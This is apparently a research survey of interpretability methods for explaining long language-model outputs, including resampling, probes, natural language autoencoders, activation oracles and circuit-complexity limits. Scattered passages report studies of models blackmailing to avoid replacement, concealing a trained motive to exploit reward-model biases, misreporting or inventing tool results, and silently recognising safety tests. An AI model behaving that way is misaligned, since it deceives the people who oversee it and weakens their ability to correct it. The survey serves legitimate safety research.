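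In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It was likely to give the wrong answer, 20, until its thirteenth sentence started a conversion to decimal, which made the correct answer, 19, far more likely. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer at once, did not detect that sentence's importance because the model had not yet done the conversion when interrupted.

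*Forking Fast* (2026) provides some evidence that a few choices matter most. With enough sampled continuations, the estimated distribution of outcomes stays fairly steady along most of a text and changes sharply at a few points, sometimes after a single token. With too few, sampling noise can look like a sharp change. For an outcome that occurs half the time, 100 continuations give a standard error of 5 percentage points, and halving that error takes 400. The paper describes a way to use fewer samples by pooling them between the points of sharp change.

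Even so, resampling takes a lot of computation. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Continuations sampled after one sentence can be reused as the ones sampled before the next, so each sentence needs about 100 new ones. If these average half the length of the trace, analysing one trace requires generating about 30 million tokens, roughly 7,000 times its length. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also points out that resampling is less local than masking, because the model then writes different text.

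### When no sentence is decisive

A sudden rise in success may not mark a decisive choice if the continuations have a length limit. A model that needs 3,000 tokens to solve a problem will fail if it starts from the beginning with a limit of 1,024, but it may succeed if it continues from near the end of an earlier attempt, because less work remains. Bulut therefore compared continuations with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. He tested two small models on 89 problems, and only one of the 178 model-problem pairs met his criteria for a real breakthrough. That low count partly reflects the 84 pairs in which the model never solved the problem and the 43 in which it solved it almost at once. In 37 of the remaining 51, a fresh attempt with 4,096 tokens would usually have succeeded too.

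Redundant sentences can make an important idea look unimportant. For example, the temperature program might have both a comment about loading all the readings and a function named `load_all_readings`. Removing either one may change nothing, because the other leads to the same design. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully handle cases like this. The model may also bring back the removed idea later, even though the replacement sentence passed the test for having a different meaning.

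*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) addressed the second problem by resampling repeatedly until an idea stayed out of the rest of the text, then calculating importance using only continuations in which nothing similar reappeared. The method was tested in a scenario where models sometimes blackmail someone, apparently to avoid being replaced. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four resampling attempts and had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The original measure had shown little difference between the kinds of sentence.

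Some influences build up gradually instead of at a single turning point. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues told a model that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and chose 40 traces in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied increasingly long openings of each trace, adding one sentence at a time, into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. An explanation that named a few important sentences would misdescribe this process, because the hint had influenced many small decisions, such as whether to reconsider a step. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

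### Resampling a program

A program has no final answer to compare, so researchers would first have to choose an outcome to measure. For the temperature program, they might run each version and count crashes. Suppose 5 of 100 programs crash when the model continues from just before `i = 0`, and 20 of 100 crash when it continues from just after. The counter then matters for whether the program crashes. It doesn't matter for whether the program loads the whole file, because the program has already done so by that point. Researchers would learn little from either result about the rest of the program's content.

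Testing every line would take about 45 million tokens, assuming 100 continuations per line and an average of 1,500 tokens each. Editing a line by hand and seeing what the model writes next would use fewer tokens, but the results can be misleading. In the blackmail tests, sentences that the researchers wrote or copied from other traces had small effects, while replacements the model generated at that point in the text had much larger ones. A hand-written alternative to `i = 0` may not fit the rest of the code, and the model may compensate for it in later code.

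Macar and colleagues also used an approach that takes less compute to study how a model judged job applicants. They generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, continued each trace only once from every sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. This gave a reliable estimate of how each group of sentences changed the chance of an interview. The same approach might show that programs with manual counters crash more often, whichever line introduces the counter. But it would describe the programs the model tends to write, while the user asked about one particular program.

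Resampling works from the text alone, so explaining how the model made a choice still requires analysing its activations at that point.

### A web agent that invented page elements

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) tried this kind of analysis on an agent using live websites. At each step, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to choose from a list of the actions available on the page. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, it named something that was not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that was not listed, although it could have clicked on "Shop". In many such cases, the agent seemed to have settled on a strategy, such as searching, that did not fit the page.

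The researchers isolated the step at which the agent named a page element. A probe could predict an invented element before the agent had written any of its action, scoring 0.80 on the scale Bulut used. Part of that score may reflect the page's difficulty, as with the probes for correctness. Steering provided stronger evidence. When the researchers changed the activations along a probe's direction just as the agent began to name the element, they corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones.

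But both the probe and the steering became much less effective when the researchers changed the action list from JSON to a numbered list, apparently because the direction had captured something about the format as well as the mistake. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not help either, since the features that best separated invented from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words.

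The researchers could not trace the mistake to a small part of the network. The best of many attempts to strengthen some attention heads and weaken some MLPs corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions. Greatly amplifying a single MLP could make the agent fail, but the agent then wrote meaningless strings instead of plausible buttons.

The action list in the input clearly mattered, but they also could not identify which of its properties led the agent to invent an element. In about half of the valid steps, corrupting the list did not change the agent's choice, because the agent had used the same element before and could recover it from its own history.

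Aghzal and colleagues tried to create matching pairs of runs for the rest of the trajectory by removing the valid action the agent had chosen. This led the agent to invent an action in only 38% of cases, and the two runs became too different to compare after a single step. The researchers could therefore detect and often correct a bad choice, but they could not establish when the agent had decided to search or what on the earlier pages had led it to search.

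## Describing internal states in words

A probe like the one for invented buttons detects only what researchers trained it to detect. Other tools describe an activation in ordinary words, which helps when researchers do not yet know what to look for. These tools do not show how the model computed the activation or later used it, but researchers can apply them at any token of a long output without first explaining the thousands of tokens before it.

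### From an activation to text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced the most ambitious of these tools, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor estimates the activation from this description alone. It keeps the model's layers up to the one the activation came from and adds a learned final step that turns their output into the estimate.

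If h is the activation and ĥ is the reconstruction, training aims to reduce

‖h − ĥ‖²

which here means the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error if ĥ were always the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5, for example, and the reconstructor's average error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

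An unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a token, because it has never received one before. Training therefore begins with a supervised stage. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. At this stage, the FVE is about 0.3 to 0.4.

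The verbaliser is then trained with reinforcement learning. It describes many activations, and a description gets a higher reward if its reconstruction error is smaller. The reconstructor is trained on the new descriptions at the same time. This training doesn't require anyone to know what the activations mean. The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

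The reward does not require readable text, so the two networks could develop a private code. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. A penalty for departing from the initial writing style helps prevent this. In the finished versions, paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

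In five tests with known answers, the descriptions became more informative during training, though some gains were small. On one classification test, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model given the original text would probably do well on all five, so the tests are better for comparing NLAs with one another than for showing that NLAs reveal anything new.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

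Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic's safety audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English requests in Russian, Arabic or another language. In all five transcripts that the researchers examined, the descriptions mentioned the language well before the model wrote any of it. In the Russian case, they mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the request. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected the cause was training examples that wrongly paired English translations of prompts with responses in the original language, and they later found such examples.

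In another case, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and relied on that answer, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive.

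Researchers can also edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They returned to the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description at the line break (along with related words), and ran both versions through the reconstructor. If Δ is the difference between the two reconstructions, they replaced the activation h with

h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

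where α sets the strength and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The model then most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

That edit named the new word, so it may simply have made "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions and steered the model accordingly, odd answers became much more common. The behaviour was fragile, though, and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

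The researchers also looked for signs that the model recognised safety tests without saying so. They described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16% of tests for destructive actions during coding and 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. Nobody can check these figures against what the model represented, but making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower them, and steering the model towards or away from awareness of being tested moved them in the expected direction.

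Sampling a long output can miss short passages that matter. In a test that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed less awareness of being tested than the model's own text did. The responses ran to several thousand tokens, and 50 samples apparently missed the short passages in which the model wrote that it might be in a test. Even descriptions of tokens right next to those passages did not mention this possibility.

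### Finding a hidden motive

For a more controlled test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Reward models are systems that score a model's answers during training. The model developed dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and an AI agent had to find their common cause.

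Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, it asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found descriptions that referred to known reward model biases. The choice of layer mattered a good deal. Descriptions from an NLA for a layer just before the middle of the network referred to reward models, while those from NLAs for a later layer referred to particular biases but not to what connected them.

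This was an improvement on earlier tools, but the agent still failed more than five-sixths of the time. The NLA also did not help it find significantly more of the odd habits. When the agent could search the pretraining data, which contained documents about the biases, a keyword search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

### Asking an activation a question

An activation oracle is also a language model that reads another model's activations, but it answers a question instead of writing a general description. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built the oracle's prompt from a question and a row of placeholder tokens, one per activation. They scaled each activation to the same magnitude as the vector already in the oracle's residual stream at its placeholder, then added it to that vector. The training questions were about system prompts, simple properties of a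 text, and the tokens before or after the activations.

The oracles sometimes reported information that was not in the text. In one test, models gave hints about a secret word that they had been trained never to output. The oracle identified the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. On a task about hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier tool scored 52%. The best oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four kinds of auditing task.

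A developer could ask an oracle whether the loop on line 180 of the temperature program is meant to include the last item, but this is a leading question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple wording changes raised or lowered the scores by about 10%. When asked about a response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. A negative answer is not conclusive either. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots in fine-tuned oracles, where an activation contains a concept but the oracle does not mention it.

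### What the model is disposed to say

The Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of tokens, so there is no second language model that could make up a story. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes how it works. At each layer, researchers measure how a tiny change in the residual stream would change the final layer's stream at the same position and at later ones. They average the results over many positions in 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. For an activation h, the lens computes

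scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where norm rescales the numbers and W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final stream into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens are those that such an activation tends to make the model write, now or later, across many contexts. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and works less well in earlier layers.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens also showed that the model had detected a bug in code it was reading. When researchers asked the model to think of a sport, it chose soccer, but after they swapped the lens's directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", it answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's top five answers 88% of the time.

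However, the part of the activations that a few lens directions can express never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. The lens also detects only concepts that fit in a single token, and it can miss information the model is using. In one experiment, the model correctly continued a passage with an adjective, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked what part of speech came next. The lens may miss much of the routine knowledge behind a line of code for the same reason.

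The method may also suit some models better than others. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the J-Lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's next token at all 11 layers tested. This is limited evidence against using the J-Lens on larger models, because GPT-2 is very small and predicting the next token is not the J-Lens's main purpose.

### One summary for many positions

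An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of the temperature program would take 1.5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Averaging the activations first and describing the average takes fewer tokens.

In June 2026, Anthropic published early results for turn-averaged sparse autoencoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained on the average residual stream of a whole turn in a conversation. If x₁ to xₙ are the streams at the turn's n tokens, the dictionary's input is

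x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) explains that averaging mostly removes details that vary from token to token but keeps broad topics and kinds of behaviour. If a dictionary has 50 active features per input, a 3,000-token program produces 50 feature activations to read instead of 150,000.

The researchers trained dictionaries of both kinds on activations from Qwen2.5-7B and compared them on a conversation in which an assistant wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The strongest features of the ordinary dictionary concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. The turn-averaged features were worse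 at showing which of ten turns they came from, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for the ordinary features. The improvement in quality held for turns 150 times longer than the average in training.

For the temperature program, a turn-averaged dictionary might produce features for Python, files and perhaps faulty loops. But a signal present at only one of 3,000 tokens contributes just 1/3,000 of its strength to the average, so a cause confined to line 180 would probably not show up.

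Averaging over a shorter stretch may work better. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave Qwen3-8B office tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and selected cases where it invented a result without saying so. The NLA's descriptions became more likely to reveal the invention as the averaging window grew, up to the length of the invented passage. On the secret-word task, any averaging made the results worse because the word was detectable mostly at a single point, the start of the response. Someone who does not know what they are looking for therefore can't know the best window in advance.

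### A readout at line 180

Suppose a developer applies an NLA to the `i` in `while i`, the last token before the faulty `<=`, and the descriptions of this token and nearby ones all mention a loop over a list and a range that includes its limit. This would suggest that the model had misjudged the range and not merely copied the `<=` from line 95. Scores for influential text could not reveal this difference.

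The developer could test this by changing "included" to "excluded" in the description and steering the model with the difference between the two versions. If the probability of `<=` fell from 60% to 20% and that of `<` rose, the description would have picked out something that affected the choice. If nothing changed, the description could still be right, because the relevant information might be in another layer or spread over several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest both among the possible reasons for the limited success of their rhyme experiment.

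Even a successful test would not show that the idea came from line 95, because the description might be the same if the model had taken the idea from the user's request or from habits it learned in training. A reading at line 180 also would not explain why the program has a manual counter, although a reading just before `i = 0` might help.

If the Jacobian lens showed "bug" at the end of line 180, it could mislead the developer into concluding that the model had detected the error before writing it. The model may not have detected the mistake until `<=` was already in the text, much as references to deception appeared only at the misreported answer in the calculator case. The developer would need readings from before the symbol to distinguish these two possibilities.

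### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

A description can be false even when its reconstruction error is low. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this by training one natural language autoencoder (NLA) in the usual way and starting another from deliberately false summaries. After reinforcement learning, the two explained almost the same fraction of the variance, 0.70 and 0.68, but 99.3% of the second NLA's claims were implausible given the text. Even in the normal NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

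One likely reason is that a few correct words are enough for a good reconstruction. The last paragraph of a description usually concerns the final token, and earlier work found that removing the other paragraphs had little effect on the reconstruction. On line 180, correctly stating that the text ends in `while i` might earn most of the reward, whatever the rest of the description claimed about ranges.

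*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or did not support more than 75% of the NLAs' claims. For example, one text gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. An NLA correctly indicated that the text was revealing a name, but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis. The measure is a little strict, because it also counts as unsupported a correct report of something that the model inferred but the text did not state.

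When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three models, a combined measure of unsupported claims and poor writing rose as reconstruction improved (correlations with FVE of 0.78 to 0.96). The descriptions also became more useful for answering questions about the text, so they contained real information alongside the invented details.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the problem lies in the reconstruction test itself. For example, a description might contain the claims that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation, so replacing the second with a false account of the activation's purpose might hardly change the reconstruction.

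Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs invent content, and they examined how true claims differ from false ones. In the NLA for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. True claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. Removing them also harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but this effect was too noisy to verify individual claims. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and confirm them by other means. They checked only claims about the text, and claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to verify.

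Changes to the training can make the descriptions more accurate. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, but the descriptions became vague with longer training of this kind. Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task so that the text had to help recover an activation from a noisy version of it. This slowed the growth of invented content while keeping much of the gain in useful information.

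### Reading an activation or guessing from the text

A verbaliser's statement about a model may be true but reflect the verbaliser's own reasoning rather than the model's. An activation can contain enough information to reconstruct much of the preceding text, and a capable verbaliser could then reason about that text as any reader would. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a model given only the text matched or beat verbalisers on a common set of tests, so success on those tests did not require access to activations. At line 180, a verbaliser that knows Python might recognise the start of a loop and describe a typical off-by-one error, whether or not such an error affected the model's choice.

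Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that an NLA is less able to make such inferences because it sees one activation rather than the whole text. Tests in which the text lacks the information provide better evidence, as with the oracles that named secret words. Bazzani and Mossing found a similar result when the information was only implicit in the text. Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying a writer's native language from NLA descriptions of a few activations than from the essay itself. Claude Opus 4.8 could infer it from the essay far more accurately than Qwen, so the information was in the text, but Qwen had apparently represented more of it than it could report.

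### What a state contains and how the model uses it

An accurate description of a state doesn't explain what the model does with it. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* makes this point about the Jacobian lens, which can show that a variable is present but not how the model computes it. Steering provides some evidence that the model uses a state, but often less than it seems to. Šekrst and Geld point out that in the experiment with odd and even numbers, the edited state could have been a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a particular answer. The model might have responded the same way in each case.

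In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether these tools help people understand the causes of a model's behaviour. Karvonen had led the work on activation oracles, and his three co-authors had helped develop NLAs. They collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary requests and edited the prompts to see what changed it. One prompt included a function with misleading parameter names, `randomNum(max, min)`. Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were called `a` and `b`.

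An AI agent had to predict from the transcript whether an edit would change the behaviour. NLAs, activation oracles and sparse dictionaries did not improve the predictions of agents from any of the three model families tested. The tools' output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. The NLA's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims about edits that did change the behaviour.

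The agent could read activations but not change them, because an intervention would have nearly given away the answer. The result is therefore not evidence against using a description to choose an experiment, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend for NLAs. Karvonen and colleagues question this use too. They found that Claude Opus could guess the cause in each of four published NLA case studies from a description of the behaviour alone. But they already knew the causes when they wrote those descriptions, and an auditor facing a new problem would have to choose among many plausible guesses.

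## Whether an explanation of a long output can be short enough to use

Even if all these tools worked perfectly, a full explanation of the temperature program might be too long to read. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku had about 235 active features per token, so the program's 3,000 tokens would involve about 705,000 feature activations. Pruning makes each graph much smaller, but if every token had a graph of 55 nodes, like the one for their acronym prompt, the graphs for the whole program would still contain 165,000 nodes. At ten seconds per node, reading them would take more than eleven 40-hour weeks.

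The estimate of 165,000 nodes may be too low, because the acronym prompt was short and pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. However, many of the nodes would be repeats, since graphs for neighbouring tokens include the same features at the same earlier positions. Even a tenth of 165,000 would be several times the number of tokens in the program.

### Reusing, grouping and selecting

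Researchers could describe a circuit once and refer back to it whenever the model uses it again. The temperature program repeats `i` and `readings` many times, and the model may well copy them with the same few mechanisms.

The best evidence for this kind of reuse comes from arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and examined the connections between features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promoted sums ending in 5, whatever the other digits were, so a single description can cover many problems.

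Outside such a narrow domain, the connections were much harder to understand. All the features read from and write to the same residual stream, so two features can be strongly connected even if they are never active together, and such a connection never affects an output. The researchers filtered out many of these by giving more weight to connections between features that are often active together. This made the remaining connections easier to understand, but it works poorly when one feature matters because it keeps another inactive.

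Circuits may also vary too much to reuse. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a study in which a common method found markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrased the prompts that defined a behaviour. If the method caused these differences, a better one might find a stable circuit. But if the model uses different circuits for different phrasings, a catalogue of circuits would have to be much longer.

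Reuse would also save the least work on unusual tokens, which are often the ones people ask about. Suppose 200 circuits accounted for 90% of the program's tokens. At 55 nodes each, describing those circuits would take 11,000 nodes, and describing the other 300 tokens separately would take another 16,500. The `<=` on line 180 could easily be one of those 300, because a description of how the model normally writes loop conditions does not explain why it got one wrong.

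Another way to shorten the explanation is to group features into larger units, and those units into steps such as "set up a counter". Researchers already group similar features by hand, but Ameisen and colleagues say this is labour-intensive and probably loses information. It also makes circuits harder to compare, because different features from the same group may be active on different prompts.

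Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*. They argue that researchers who simplify a model this way supply many of the categories themselves and may then mistake them for discoveries about the model. For example, a programmer would describe the design of the temperature program as "load the whole file first", but the model may have no internal state that corresponds to that description. Researchers can partly guard against this mistake with interventions. If changing one group of features made the model write a program that handles each reading as it arrives, they would have some reason to think the category corresponds to something in the model.

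Explaining only the passages that matter would shorten the explanation most. An explanation of five tokens, with 300 nodes each, would have 1,500 nodes, which a patient person could read in an afternoon. But somebody has to choose the five tokens, and while span attribution and resampling can suggest candidates, resampling a whole program takes a lot of computation.

### Whether a short explanation has to exist

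Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that anyone can explain a large model both briefly and faithfully. The weights of the most advanced models take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. They argue that if a paragraph could capture a model's behaviour, it might be possible to make the model far smaller, and nobody would have needed such a complex system. They expect any short explanation to leave out rare cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer, and these are often the cases in which a system is dangerous.

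One of Hendrycks and Hiscott's examples is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. DeepMind researchers spent months identifying parts of the model that seemed to perform a particular task, but those parts did less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that researchers should study models from the top down, as meteorologists study weather without following every molecule.

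This is a strong argument against a short description of everything a model does, but it applies much less to a single output. A model's weights hold what it knows about chemistry and French, most of which has no bearing on line 180. "The model copied the symbol from line 95" could be true and all the user wanted to know. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the related point that how precise an explanation should be depends on what someone wants to do with it. A rough explanation may be enough to steer a model, while a guarantee about its behaviour may require a very precise one. The objection about rare cases becomes stronger when the user asks whether the model will make the same mistake again, because that depends on programs it has not yet written.

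Other critics appeal to computational irreducibility. The only way to find out what a computationally irreducible process will do is to run it. By contrast, an astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a thousand years without simulating every moment in between. If language models are computationally irreducible, no short description could replace the 3,000 forward passes that produced the program.

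The argument rests largely on an analogy with ecosystems and brains, and it is mainly about prediction. The user already has the program, and an event nobody could have predicted may still have a simple explanation afterwards. Irreducibility would matter more if the user asked what the model would write for a different request, because running the model may be the quickest way to find out.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a more hopeful conjecture, which they call the principle of explanatory optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligence, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope includes neural networks. The weak form covers only most of the important behaviour. The conjecture would fail if models relied heavily on "alien concepts", which affect what a model does but can't be translated into human terms.

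Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the field cannot succeed unless at least the weak form is true, but they offer no arguments for its truth and do not define the relevant class of intelligences. The strong form assumes that people have enough time, good explanations and memory aids, so it could be true even if an explanation of the temperature program took a year to read. A shorter explanation also isn't necessarily clearer. They point out that a zip file is smaller than the original but does not obviously help anyone understand it.

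### How hard it is to find a small circuit

Even if a short explanation exists, it may be hard to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this problem mathematically for MLPs. In one version, the task is to find a small enough set of neurons that, on its own, reproduces the network's output on a single input. If M is the network, x the input and u the size limit, the circuit C must satisfy

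C(x) = M(x), with |C| ≤ u

where |C| is the number of neurons in the circuit. Trying every possible set quickly becomes hopeless. A network with only 50 neurons has more than a quadrillion of them.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed circuit by running it on the input and comparing the outputs. But no known method finds such a circuit quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

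Finding the smallest circuit remains hard even for networks with few layers. Accepting a slightly larger circuit doesn't make the search tractable in general, and neither does allowing the method to fail occasionally. The problem appears to be even harder if the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, because then checking a proposed circuit is hard too. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that work on a set of test examples may fail on other inputs.

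Adolfi and colleagues did find an easier problem that is still useful to solve, which is finding a quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit reproduces the model's output and contains at least one known neuron whose removal would change that output. A computer can find one quickly, but it may contain many unnecessary neurons. One well-known automatic method tests components one at a time and removes those that have little effect on the model's behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues believe this method is good at finding quasi-minimal circuits but is unlikely to solve the harder problem. Someone who used it on line 180 might get a correct circuit that was far larger than necessary.

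These results concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can be both fast and correct for every network. But the results do not show that small circuits are rare, or that the networks people train are hard cases. Satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true, is also NP-complete, yet programs called solvers often handle large examples of it. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate the single-input circuit problem into satisfiability and use the same solvers.

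Trained networks might also have a structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. More recently, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) described an automated way to find circuits with provable guarantees in standard vision models. This suggests that worst-case hardness need not prevent useful results, but it doesn't show that the method would work for a language model writing code.

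### What a guarantee costs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much precision an explanation loses as it gets shorter. They trained 151 very small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLPs, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head attended about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the next number down, and copied whatever it attended to.

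The researchers used this explanation to prove that a model's accuracy was at least a certain level. They wrote 102 kinds of proof and counted the operations a computer would need to carry out each one. These are three of them, with average results:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the model's structure to check only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
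| Also use the way attention grows with the size of a number | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first and still guarantees most of the accuracy. The third uses more of the explanation and is even shorter, but its guarantee is much weaker.

The guarantee weakens because a proof must cover the worst case for anything it leaves out. Suppose two parts of a model contribute −3 and +5 to a score on one input, and +6 and −4 on another. The total is 2 both times. A proof that bounds each part separately must cover the case where −3 and −4 occur together, so it can guarantee only that the total is at least −7.

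The problem gets worse as small errors pass through more steps. When the researchers simplified several of the model's matrices separately, the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up in practice. If so, Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubts apply even to much simpler systems than the two had in mind.

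Better understanding of a model made some guarantees stronger at the same length. In one comparison, using the fact that some parts of the model hardly vary with certain inputs raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% for about the same number of operations. Guarantees also tended to be stronger for models that matched the simplified explanation more closely.

Someone who wants to know why line 180 mistakenly contains `<=` does not need a guarantee about all possible inputs. A company that wanted to rule out such errors in every program would need something closer to that guarantee, and for a model vastly more complex than those Gross and colleagues studied. They suggest that future work might settle for arguments about typical cases instead of the worst case.

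### Agents that write explanations

If a full explanation has to be long, AI systems could write it and then pick out the parts a person needs. Barez and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which a language model reads passages that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. Another model uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on new text. If the predictions are poor, the first model tries again. Newer systems also explain circuits, and some agents choose their own tools and experiments.

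For example, an agent might investigate whether a model has a hidden gender bias. It could train a probe to test whether the activations contain information about gender, then change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model's answer changes. The agent would also find the right layers and token positions itself.

Agents could do this at many more tokens than people can, because many copies could work at once. This could still take a lot of computing. If an agent read 2,000 tokens of examples for each feature, labelling all 30 million features in the largest Haiku transcoder would mean reading 60 billion tokens. Researchers would have to label the features only once per transcoder, though, and could then use the labels for every program the model wrote.

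Accuracy is a bigger concern. Tigges and colleagues tested AI-written descriptions of neurons, which did best on a fairly easy test. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels for their graphs but generally found human labels more reliable.

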